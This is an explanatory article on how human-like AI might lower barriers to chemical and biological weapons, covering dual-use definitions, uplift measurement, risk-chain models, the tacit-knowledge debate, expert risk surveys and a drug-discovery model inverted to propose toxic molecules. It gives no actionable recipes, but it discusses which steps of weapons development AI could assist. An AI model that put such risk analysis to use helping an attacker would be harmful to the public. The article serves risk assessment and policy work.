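# Dual-use risks of human-like AI and new weapons of mass destruction

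## What do "dual use", "weapon of mass destruction" and "human-like AI" mean?

Human-like AI systems converse, explain and reason in ordinary language, as a colleague or teacher would. The abilities that make them useful to students, chemists and programmers might also help someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, a possibility specialists call a dual-use risk. Most of the vocabulary predates these systems and comes from arms control, export law and biology. Some of the terms have more than one meaning, and people who disagree about AI and weapons are sometimes using the same word for different things.

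### Two senses of dual use

In export law, "dual use" concerns the distinction between civilian and military uses. Export officials want to know whether a machine or a chemical bound for a factory could end up in an arsenal. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) quotes the US export regulations, under which a dual-use item has civil applications as well as "terrorism and military or weapons of mass destruction (WMD)-related applications". The classic case is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme whose physics led to both nuclear power and the atomic bomb.

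Biologists mostly use "dual use" differently, to describe research that could bring both benefit and harm, whoever does the work and whoever might misuse it. Research in a civilian public health laboratory can be dual-use in this sense. In 2012 two teams published experiments that had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They defended the work as preparation for a pandemic, while critics thought it created the danger it was meant to guard against. The dispute, which was not about military applications, led to a freeze on US federal funding for such experiments that lasted until 2017.

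Grinbaum and Adomaitis credit the most widely accepted definition of dual-use research of concern to the Fink report, a 2004 study of biological research by the US National Research Council. They define it as research that, based on current knowledge, "could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies" that others could directly divert, or that could threaten public health, agriculture, wildlife, the environment or national security. Because the definition includes knowledge, it can cover a published finding as well as a physical product. The word "reasonably" limits the concern to what a competent person could foresee.

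Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that a technology should count as dual-use when someone can demonstrate its potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence. They note that a broader definition, covering anything with good and bad uses, would include kitchen knives, which account for at least half of knife crimes. Nobody holds a knife-maker responsible for a stabbing, but that reasoning doesn't extend to the makers of a technology that could cause mass casualties.

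The pair then apply the benefit-and-harm sense to language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. They see nothing in the Fink report's wording that confines it to the life sciences. They take seven categories of worrying experiment drawn up by a US biosecurity board and rewrite each one for AI, with uneven results. The category about widening the range of hosts that a germ can infect adapts reasonably well into a point about cost, that cheap models widen the range of people who can misuse them. The category about defeating immunity becomes a complaint that text generators have advanced faster than the tools for detecting generated text, which is little more than a metaphor. Most of the harms they list come from disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks, not weapons of mass destruction.

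Their general argument is stronger than the category-by-category one. A language model has no single purpose, so its makers cannot list its uses in advance. It also spreads more easily than a nuclear weapon, which takes a government's effort and rare materials that international bodies monitor. Small groups, they say, can reproduce a capable model cheaply, but their main example, Stanford's Alpaca, was an inexpensive adaptation of a model that Meta had already trained. Training a leading model from scratch takes data centres that few companies can afford. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on powerful models belongs in the dual-use category, but that this is no reason to prohibit it.

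AI researchers had taken up the term five years earlier. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) used it in both senses. They wrote that people can put AI to civilian and military uses and, more broadly, to beneficial and harmful ends. They called AI "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is", which implies that designers cannot simply remove the harmful uses. For instance, a program that searches software for flaws can help both defenders and attackers. They drew lessons from fields with longer experience of the problem. In computer security, people who discover a serious flaw often keep it quiet until the vendor has repaired it. In biosecurity, they saw the argument over experiments like the H5N1 ones as a model of healthy debate about how much to disclose. Their scenarios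 dealt with hacking, drones and propaganda, but one of their forecasts also applies directly to weapons of mass destruction. They expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, because it cheaply does work that used to require skilled human labour.

### Weapons of mass destruction

The phrase "weapon of mass destruction" is older than any agreed definition. The Archbishop of Canterbury used it in 1937 with the bombing of Guernica in mind, which was carried out with conventional bombs. After Hiroshima, diplomats needed a more exact definition. The job went to the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments, which had to decide which weapons lay outside its remit. Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed a definition based on scale alone, covering any invention that could kill and destroy as widely as "a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake", as TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reported.

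The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) reproduces the definition that the commission adopted in 1948. The definition covers "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons listed. Writers on AI risk usually mean the four listed classes, which they shorten to CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

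The test can cover new kinds of weapon because it refers only to a weapon's effect, not to how it works, what it contains or who builds it. An invention that nobody could have described in 1948 would still qualify if it did comparable damage. The commission's list included radiological weapons, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, even though none existed in 1948. The UN office noted in 1990 that no one was known to be producing them.

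How much damage is "comparable" is harder to say, because the listed weapons differ so much. *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, published by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, argues against grouping them at all. Weight for weight, it says, chemical munitions are less lethal than nuclear ones by many orders of magnitude, while the potential of biological weapons is "undemonstrated and inherently uncertain". It proposes "weapons of terror" as a better label for chemical arms. The UN wording has survived this objection, but it is loose, since a new weapon would pass the 1948 test if it matched either a nerve agent or a hydrogen bomb. A warning that AI could help with "weapons of mass destruction" might therefore refer to dangers of very different sizes, so it helps to ask which class of weapon the speaker means.

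States still use the 1948 definition. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017) ties "new types" of weapons of mass destruction to that definition and states the Assembly's determination to prevent them from emerging. Despite its title, the resolution bans no specific weapon. It asks the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, to monitor the matter and to recommend talks once someone has identified a specific new type. The text does not mention AI. In November 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the latest version of the resolution. Belarus sponsored it, and the Belarusian foreign ministry said that 177 states voted in favour, a statement relayed by both Life.ru's *177 стран ООН поддержали резолюцию о запрете нового оружия массового уничтожения* (2026) and SB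 News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*. Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Pakistan were among the co-authors. A ban with inspections would be harder to win such broad support for than a commitment to monitor.

### What a language model is, and what makes it human-like

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole passage:

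$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text. They adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. After this training, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into the assistant that people know, developers train it further on sample answers, on people's judgements of which answers are better, and on problems with checkable solutions.

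"Human-like" describes how an AI system behaves in use and does not imply that it has a mind. Grinbaum and Adomaitis say that chatbots acquire human qualities "by projection", meaning that users attribute these qualities to them. They also list the imitation of human speech and thought among the features that distinguish language models from other software. In 2023, they identified impersonation and the exploitation of individuals as the dangers of this imitation. For weapons, the relevant resemblance is to a tutor or a technician.

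The most obvious human-like feature is dialogue in ordinary language. A person who doesn't know the technical name for a problem can describe it clumsily and still get a relevant reply, while a search engine might need the right keyword. Unlike a textbook page, which is the same for every reader, the reply also fits the person asking, because the model continues a text that includes everything the user has typed. A question that mentions a cheap oven and two failed loaves therefore gets a different answer from one written by a professional baker.

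Most leading models also accept images, which software converts into numbers that the network processes alongside the text. A user can photograph the failed loaf instead of describing it. The system will answer the fortieth question about the loaf as readily as the first, and it can carry out a task with many steps without a person prompting each one.

The last feature is the ability to act through tools. The model writes a command, and an ordinary program runs it and returns the result as text for the model to work from. With a web browser, a programming environment or a link to laboratory software, a model can carry out a task as well as explain it. Developers call such a system an agent.

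In late 2026, the strongest public models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they can work in large teams of agents. AI systems have also settled famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Describing chatbots as fluent but unreliable search engines was reasonable in 2023 but is now badly out of date.

Biological design tools matter here as well as general-purpose language models. These tools are specialised models that scientists train on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict or design molecules. Most have no conversational interface, and their users need to know what to ask for and what to do with the output. Language models with access to tools can increasingly operate this software for a user, so the distinction between language models and biological design tools is less clear than it used to be.

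### Uplift

An impressive answer from a model does not show that the model made any difference, because the person asking might have managed without it. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift: how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. In its simplest form it is a difference between two success rates:

$$\text{uplift}=P(\text{success}\mid\text{internet and AI})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{internet only})$$

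If 10 of 40 beginners bake a decent sourdough loaf using only the internet, and 16 of another 40 do so using the internet and a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is 15 percentage points.

Suppose the comparison group had worked with nothing, not even a recipe, and only one of the 40 had succeeded. The chatbot's apparent contribution would rise to 37.5 points, but most of that would reflect help that any cookery site already provides. Similarly, someone who wants to build a weapon already has search engines, libraries and published papers, and withholding a model takes none of those away. A developer or a government can affect only what the model adds to those sources.

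But the internet is an awkward baseline. Search engines now place AI-written answers above their results, so an experimenter who wants an "internet only" group has to block features that ordinary users see every day. The baseline also varies from person to person. A beginner working alone may gain a lot from a chatbot, while someone with a trained chemist for a friend may gain very little, so an uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing who took part and what they were trying to do. Success rates also don't measure time saved, which matters more for some tasks. Two groups may finish equally often even though one takes half the time.

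## How could an AI built for helpful conversation lower the barriers to weapons?

Most warnings about uplift rest on the same short argument:

1. Few people have both the wish to cause mass harm and the skill to do it.
2. The skill takes years of training, and its scarcity stops many would-be attackers.
3. An assistant that teaches, adapts its answers to the user and helps when something goes wrong can supply some of the missing skill.
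4. As such assistants spread, more of the people who want to cause mass harm will therefore be able to.

According to this argument, an AI could lower the barriers to weapons just by giving ordinary help to the wrong person, even if it doesn't invent weapons or have hostile aims of its own. But all the argument's premises could be true and the added danger still tiny if lack of skill is a minor obstacle compared with lack of money, materials or patience. Much of the disagreement is about how much skill matters compared with these other obstacles.

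### From Joy to Amodei

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired magazine. He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he expected to dominate the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely protected information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote, and he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication would make it worse, since an engineered organism can keep copying itself, while a bomb explodes only once.

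Joy makes the point about motive and skill in an aside in his essay. He had been reading Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he wrote. Kaczynski had the grievance and the discipline, but his training in mathematics had not taught him how to make a biological weapon.

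Using technical knowledge takes more than finding it, though Joy wrote as if the two were the same. In 2000, a novice who found a technical paper in a library usually couldn't understand it, and no novice since then has caused mass destruction with any of the three technologies Joy discussed. An AI assistant that could explain the paper would close part of the gap between finding knowledge and using it.

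Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds on Joy's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He quotes Joy at length and takes a section title from him, "A surprising and terrible empowerment". Amodei thinks Joy saw the problem early, but he rejects Joy's remedy, which was to give up whole areas of technology.

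Amodei also argues that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, so that the people most able to cause a catastrophe are the least likely to want one. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose. Besides Kaczynski, the exceptions he names are Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He considers them rare and notes that none managed to use a contagious disease. He fears that a capable assistant would give a "disturbed loner" the ability of a trained virologist without the virologist's reasons to hold back.

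Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against this picture. He replies that this is to be expected if attacks are difficult, because the people who succeed will be skilled, whatever the relation between skill and motive in the wider population. The education of known terrorists is therefore weak evidence of how many unskilled people would attack if they could. Amodei takes school shootings, which require little skill, as a sign that many would. The comparison is limited, because a shooting can be over in minutes and the projects he has in mind would take months.

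The historical record can't settle the matter either, since two explanations fit it equally well. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and argues that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. The other explanation is that hardly anyone wants to kill in this way, in which case easier access to expertise would change much less.

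Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that disease may not appeal to violent people, though he says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Disease might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim, and it doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. A project lasting months also takes more patience than most disturbed people have, even with an AI to guide them. In a footnote, he observes that the methods of mass murderers follow fashions, with serial killing common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings from the 1990s, though no new technology caused the change. This suggests that people don't adopt a method just because it is available, but also that one well-publicised case could bring imitators. Amodei calls luck of this kind "very flimsy protection", because patient, ideologically driven groups exist and the motive only has to arise once. He would bet against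 an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of users.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the models he is warning about and presents itself as the careful developer, so his account needs the same checking as any interested party's. He writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The essay doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at that figure or give the starting likelihood, so readers can't tell how large the increase is in absolute terms.

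### Knowledge, conversation or action

"Human-like AI" bundles together several abilities, and the argument changes depending on which of them is supposed to help the attacker.

An AI could lower the barriers to weapons by supplying expert knowledge, but this adds little danger if people can already find that knowledge elsewhere. In 2023, sceptics argued that models provided nothing people couldn't find on Google. Amodei replies that this was never true, because a search doesn't turn up certain key steps or much of the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models already went beyond Google on some points. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the obvious way to prove that a model can provide dangerous information missing from the internet is to publish that information, which would be irresponsible.

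Amodei puts more weight on the conversation. He writes that his concern is an assistant that guides an average person through a long process, as technical support guides someone with a broken computer, and "not merely fixed or static knowledge". Even if a home router's manual lists every fault and a support technician knows nothing beyond it, the technician can still help by asking which lights are blinking, ruling out two causes, suggesting something to try, and asking again if that fails.

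On this view, the design choices that make an assistant pleasant to use could also lower the barriers to weapons. Patience, plain language and attention to the user's own situation turn information into something a beginner can act on. A single leaked fact is therefore a poor measure of danger. Amodei makes this point about people who get a forbidden detail out of a model and announce that its protections have failed, because the help he fears would extend over weeks or months.

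An AI that can act could also remove the need to learn, because it would do the work itself instead of teaching the user how. The "powerful AI" Amodei describes could order materials and direct experiments as well as answer questions. Software has largely reached this point, and users no longer need to be programmers to get a program written. Laboratory work is further off. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and mentioned the worry that AI might direct automated laboratories, but they knew of no public experiments on it.

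Conversation seems to best explain why beginners in particular would gain from a chatbot. Experts can already read the literature and diagnose most failures, and might get more from an agent that saves them time. This is a judgement based on how the systems work. The usual uplift trial can't confirm it because it measures the combined effect of everything the chatbot does.

### The risk chain

How much it matters that AI helps beginners depends on how many beginners there are. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), written before the chatbot era, Sandberg and Nelson asked whether the greater biological danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few people with many. They modeled a harmful event as the end of a chain of N steps, beginning with someone's intent, and an actor has to get through every step.

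One can write the expected number of successful attacks per year as a sum over groups of people:

$$E=\sum_g n_g\,a_g\,s_g,\qquad s_g=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_{g,i}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of people in group $g$, $a_g$ is the share of them who make an attempt in a given year, and $s_g$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. An attempt has to pass every step, so $s_g$ is the product of the probabilities $p_{g,i}$ of passing each step $i$. Sandberg and Nelson assume that the steps are independent and that "power", roughly an actor's resources and abilities, follows a power law, with very many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve as power increases. It is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones.

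Attacks that require many steps favour strong actors, because a small disadvantage at each step multiplies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong actor passes each step 90% of the time and a weak one 50%. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 35% of the time and the weak one about 0.1%, a ratio of roughly 360 to 1. Even if weak actors outnumber strong ones by 100 to 1, strong actors carry out most successful attacks. With only four steps, the ratio drops to about 10 to 1, so weak actors carry out most of them. Sandberg and Nelson report the same pattern in general form. If an event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, but weaker actors "can quickly overtake" as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most.

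In this model, an AI assistant could raise the chance of passing some steps or make a step so easy that it hardly counts. The table below compares a few experts with many novices. Every number in it is invented, and each success rate is for a whole attempt.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Attempts per person per year | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Attempts per year | 0.01 | 10 |
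| Chance of success without AI | 20% | 0.01% |
| Successes per year without AI | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Chance of success with AI | 40% | 0.1% |
| Successes per year with AI | 0.004 | 0.010 |

Without AI, the two groups together produce 0.003 successes a year, or about one every 330 years, and experts account for two-thirds of them. With AI, the total rises to 0.014 a year, or about one every 70 years, and novices account for most of it. Even then, 999 in 1,000 novice attempts fail. If an experimenter gave the assistant to 40 novices, there would be a 96% chance that all of them failed, and the experimenter might reasonably report that the AI made no visible difference.

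The example leads to the opposite conclusion if novices start with one chance in ten million instead of one in ten thousand, because a tenfold improvement then adds practically nothing. The conclusion depends on the real starting figure, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has tried to put defensible numbers into a model of this kind. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers only the scenario in which an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic. Righetti divides the relevant population into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He estimates that roughly 20% of the first group, 1% of the second and 0.1% of the third could do the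 technical work today. He then supposes that a future AI raises these shares to 40%, 11% and 1% and also gives competent help with planning.

In his central estimates, AI raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages that reflect a small chance of a very large disaster. His ranges are very wide, with a 90% interval of 0.15% to 13% for the yearly chance with AI. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were a little lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. All of these estimates assume that nobody adds further protections.

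Amodei expects trained people to be the least willing to make an attempt, but Righetti supposes that biologists with doctorates are about ten times as likely to make one as people with a bachelor's degree. Even so, multiplying Righetti's central figures for numbers, ability and willingness shows novices coming to dominate. Biologists make up about half of the capable people who would try at present, but only about a tenth once the AI is available. The barrier-lowering argument therefore works without Amodei's negative correlation between training and willingness, as long as there is a large population of novices and their ability really improves.

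### Tacit knowledge, organisation and materials

The main objection is that AI cannot produce that improvement, because a chatbot supplies text and a lack of information was never what stopped people. A weapon also takes tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by doing), a working organisation, equipment and materials.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, made this case in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* by examining the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of Aum Shinrikyo. According to a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, she found that all of them produced little of military use despite enormous spending, because of management problems as much as scientific ones. Difficult projects depend on know-how in people's heads, good incentives, contact between teams and coordination between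 phases of the work. Secrecy damages all of these, partly because managers have to trust what their subordinates tell them. The reviewer was inclined to accept the conclusion but had not checked the history behind it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's five cases should lower estimates of what a person with a chatbot could do. Governments with money, staff and years to spend had trouble making biological weapons, and a chatbot gives its user no staff. But four of the cases were states, which generally want a dependable weapon they can store and use on command, and someone who would settle for one crude attack has an easier task. The fifth, the cult Aum Shinrikyo, is the closest match to the people Amodei worries about, and it supports her view more than his. One member had university training in virology, but the cult's attempts at biological weapons still failed.

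History also supports the objection, since people were predicting biology for amateurs long before chatbots. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, listed among the "myths" of their field the idea that a growing community of do-it-yourself biologists could offer bioterrorists knowledge, tools and equipment. They traced it to a 2003 article that began "The advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off". A writer in 2008 imagined almost anybody of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. The concern about AI is different because a chatbot, unlike a commercial kit, can offer advice on what went wrong. But similar warnings have been premature before, which is a good reason to ask for evidence.

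In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues called for researchers to analyse the whole chain of steps leading to harm, instead of testing a model's knowledge of biology. The group's 13 members came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral. They found that the most alarming early study of chatbots had no internet-only comparison, and that the trials with one had found no statistically significant uplift. Their deeper complaint was that those who warned of the danger had a weak "threat model", meaning an account of who would do what, and how that would lead to harm. Getting better information is an early step in a long process, and they knew of no study that connected it to success in the later steps. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

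That request is hard to dispute. The conclusion that current models posed no immediate risk was weaker, for two reasons. First, when a task takes several steps, raising the chance of success at one step raises the chance of overall success, unless another step is close to impossible. Information could therefore be important even if it is only one step. Second, a small trial can easily miss an effect that would matter across millions of people, as the invented example shows.

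The 2024 review's conclusion was also about the models of its time, so it doesn't support claims about today's systems. The review said that biological harms from AI "remain a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and that dismissing them would be irresponsible. It quoted OpenAI's assessment that its o1 models could not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". By April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its position, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Righetti quotes the company's warning that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices".

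Michael Montague, a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, makes a more radical version of the objection in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023). He takes up Sandberg and Nelson's point that the hardest step limits everyone, and argues that one step towards a global biological catastrophe is at least tens of thousands of times harder than those before it, so only well-resourced actors could ever pass it. In his view, more intelligence wouldn't help because it can't replace missing data about the world. He compares this to the equation Y = X + 7, which no mathematician can solve without being told X or Y. If he is right, a chatbot would help with the easy steps but barely change the outcome.

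Montague derived his factor of tens of thousands from general principles, not from measurement. His model concerns new agents capable of global harm, and he says much less about smaller attacks. An attack that killed a few thousand people would fall outside his argument but would still be among the worst terrorist attacks in history.

### The case against relying on inexperience

Two replies have tried to show that tacit knowledge protects less than its defenders think. The first is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the research institute RAND. Brent and McKelvey draw on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry and built a bomb, and on earlier attempts to document difficult biological work, to derive a set of elements that make a technical project succeed. They argue that a language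 model can describe those elements in words. They then talked with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), judged the guidance accurate on a test task, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They warn that safety tests that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier create false security.

The Norwegian case is good evidence that determination can make up for the lack of a laboratory career, but weaker evidence of what AI adds. The man involved succeeded without a chatbot, so if guidance was enough for him, it was already available. The case points to a danger from AI only if a model's guidance is much better than what he had, because it responds to the user's own mistakes. The conversations support this to some extent, but they show only that the guidance was accurate. Only experiments with people can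 test whether a beginner could carry it out. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology, where the material is alive and failures can be harder to interpret.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published the other reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, on 28 October 2026. Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues wrote it, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to the judgement of a veteran scientist, which makes many obstacles of varying difficulty look like a single insurmountable one.

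They cite earlier work that divides tacit knowledge by why it is hard to pass on. Some of it is judgement that an expert could write down but hasn't, some is muscle memory, and some exists only in the coordinated work of a group. They argue that, for security, it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn and whether a dangerous outcome requires it. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to carry out a procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, and expert judgement takes even longer.

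Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn the quicker skills. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM biological engineering competition each year. Those students mostly learn from teachers in equipped laboratories, which someone working alone in secret would not have. Still, teenagers acquire basic laboratory competence, which suggests that it doesn't require rare talent.

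Their argument also depends on the claim that "the simplest path for biological misuse only requires foundational lab skills". If that is true, inexperience delays an attacker by months. If the simplest path also needs expert judgement, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's barrier remains for anyone working without help. The claim is nearly impossible to test in public because a convincing demonstration would itself be a serious hazard. Some of the disagreement may also arise because Montague is thinking of a global catastrophe and SecureBio of the easiest harmful outcome.

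The distinction between manual skills and judgement changes what one should expect from AI. Sceptics have usually said that a chatbot can't teach manual skills, which is largely true. But if those skills take weeks to learn and judgement takes years, judgement is the greater barrier, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure from a description is much closer to what a conversational assistant is built to do. Trials are needed to measure how well models do this for people working in a laboratory. Advice alone doesn't supply materials or organisation.

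### How experts rank the risk

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with guidance from over 100 experts, says that advances in AI's scientific abilities had "heightened concerns about misuse in biological weapons development", and lists this among the main developments of the previous year. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models do help, because poor tests could also fail to rule it out.

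*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who assessed 24 risks for the five years to 2030. The survey ran over three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see those of the others and may then revise their own. "Weapons and cyberattacks" tied with dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective measures. When all the participants named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% chose it, more than chose any other risk.

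These figures cover more than weapons of mass destruction. The category combines CBRN weapons with malware, high-yield explosives and autonomous weapons, so an expert who worried only about hacking would also have rated it highly. "Catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions, so a severe enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Righetti's estimate for his one narrow scenario, about 1% a year with a more capable AI and no new protections, would come to roughly 5% over the same period. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies. They also mention forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though those forecasts were for events that would kill hundreds of millions.

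## Could AI lead to kinds of weapon that did not exist before?

Warnings about AI and weapons often combine three claims without distinguishing them. The first, the barrier-lowering argument, is that AI helps more people make existing weapons. The second is that AI helps experts design new ones. The third is that AI can be part of a new weapon, as when software chooses a drone's targets. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a chatbot could help a beginner with old methods even if it couldn't produce original ideas. A government laboratory could also develop something new with a design program that beginners couldn't understand.

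### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The usual way of separating access from design comes from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which introduced the term "biological design tool". Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued that language models mainly widen access to what some people can already do. Biological design tools mainly help people who are already skilled, and they could raise the "ceiling of harm", meaning the worst that the most capable actors could do. His scheme has four cases, all of which assume that nobody adds safeguards:

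| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without biological design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can do what only a few can do now |
| With biological design tools | The most capable people can do worse | More people can do worse |

The sum over groups of attackers in the risk-chain model counts successful attacks and ignores their size. Including the average harm of a success, $h_g$, gives the expected harm per year:

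$$H=\sum_g n_g\,a_g\,s_g\,h_g$$

A language model mostly raises $s_g$, the chance of success, for novices, while a design tool mostly raises $h_g$, the harm caused by a success, for experts. Because the terms multiply, a group that became twice as likely to succeed and three times as harmful when it did would cause six times the expected harm. Sandbrink singled out the interaction between the two kinds of AI as needing close attention.

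He also wrote that the risks he described were "still largely speculative". The design tools of 2023 could produce proteins with fairly simple, single functions, but they were far from able to design an organism. He expected the tools to improve, and thought they might tempt states as well as terrorists. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. If AI made such weapons more predictable, governments might lose one practical reason for doing without them.

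The field has grown quickly since then. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The count includes all such tools, not just dangerous ones, and the same kinds of model helped researchers develop vaccines and treatments during the COVID-19 pandemic. The spread across so many countries does suggest that no single government could control the field by regulating its own laboratories.

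Sandbrink expected his two categories to merge. He thought that language models might let people operate design tools in ordinary language, that AI laboratory assistants might help turn designs into physical agents, and that language models might eventually design better than the specialised tools. AI agents can already run design tools for their users, but someone still has to test the designs in a laboratory, because most fail or need adjusting. An AI agent therefore gives a novice access to a design tool, but not the full ability of the expert who normally uses it. If designs began to work at the first attempt, the novice's disadvantage would shrink, and Sandbrink noted that design tools would then lower barriers by themselves.

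This overlap makes it hard to protect against one kind of AI at a time. Some developers of biological models leave risky data out of training, and some language model developers set a separate, higher capability threshold for help with novel weapons.

### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

The best-known demonstration of AI-assisted weapon design used a drug-discovery program, not a chatbot. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reported that the organisers of a security conference had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to speak about how others might misuse such technology. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at the company prepared for the talk by trying such misuse on a computer.

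Their software proposes new molecules and normally steers away from toxic ones. The team reversed that aim, and in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, the program proposed some 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The molecules included known chemical weapons and many new and potentially toxic substances. Urbina said it "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The team published the result in 2022 but withheld the list of molecules and made none of them.

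The experiment is good evidence that the harmful use can't be separated from the helpful one. To keep a medicine from poisoning patients, a model has to predict what is poisonous, and the same prediction can be used to cause harm.

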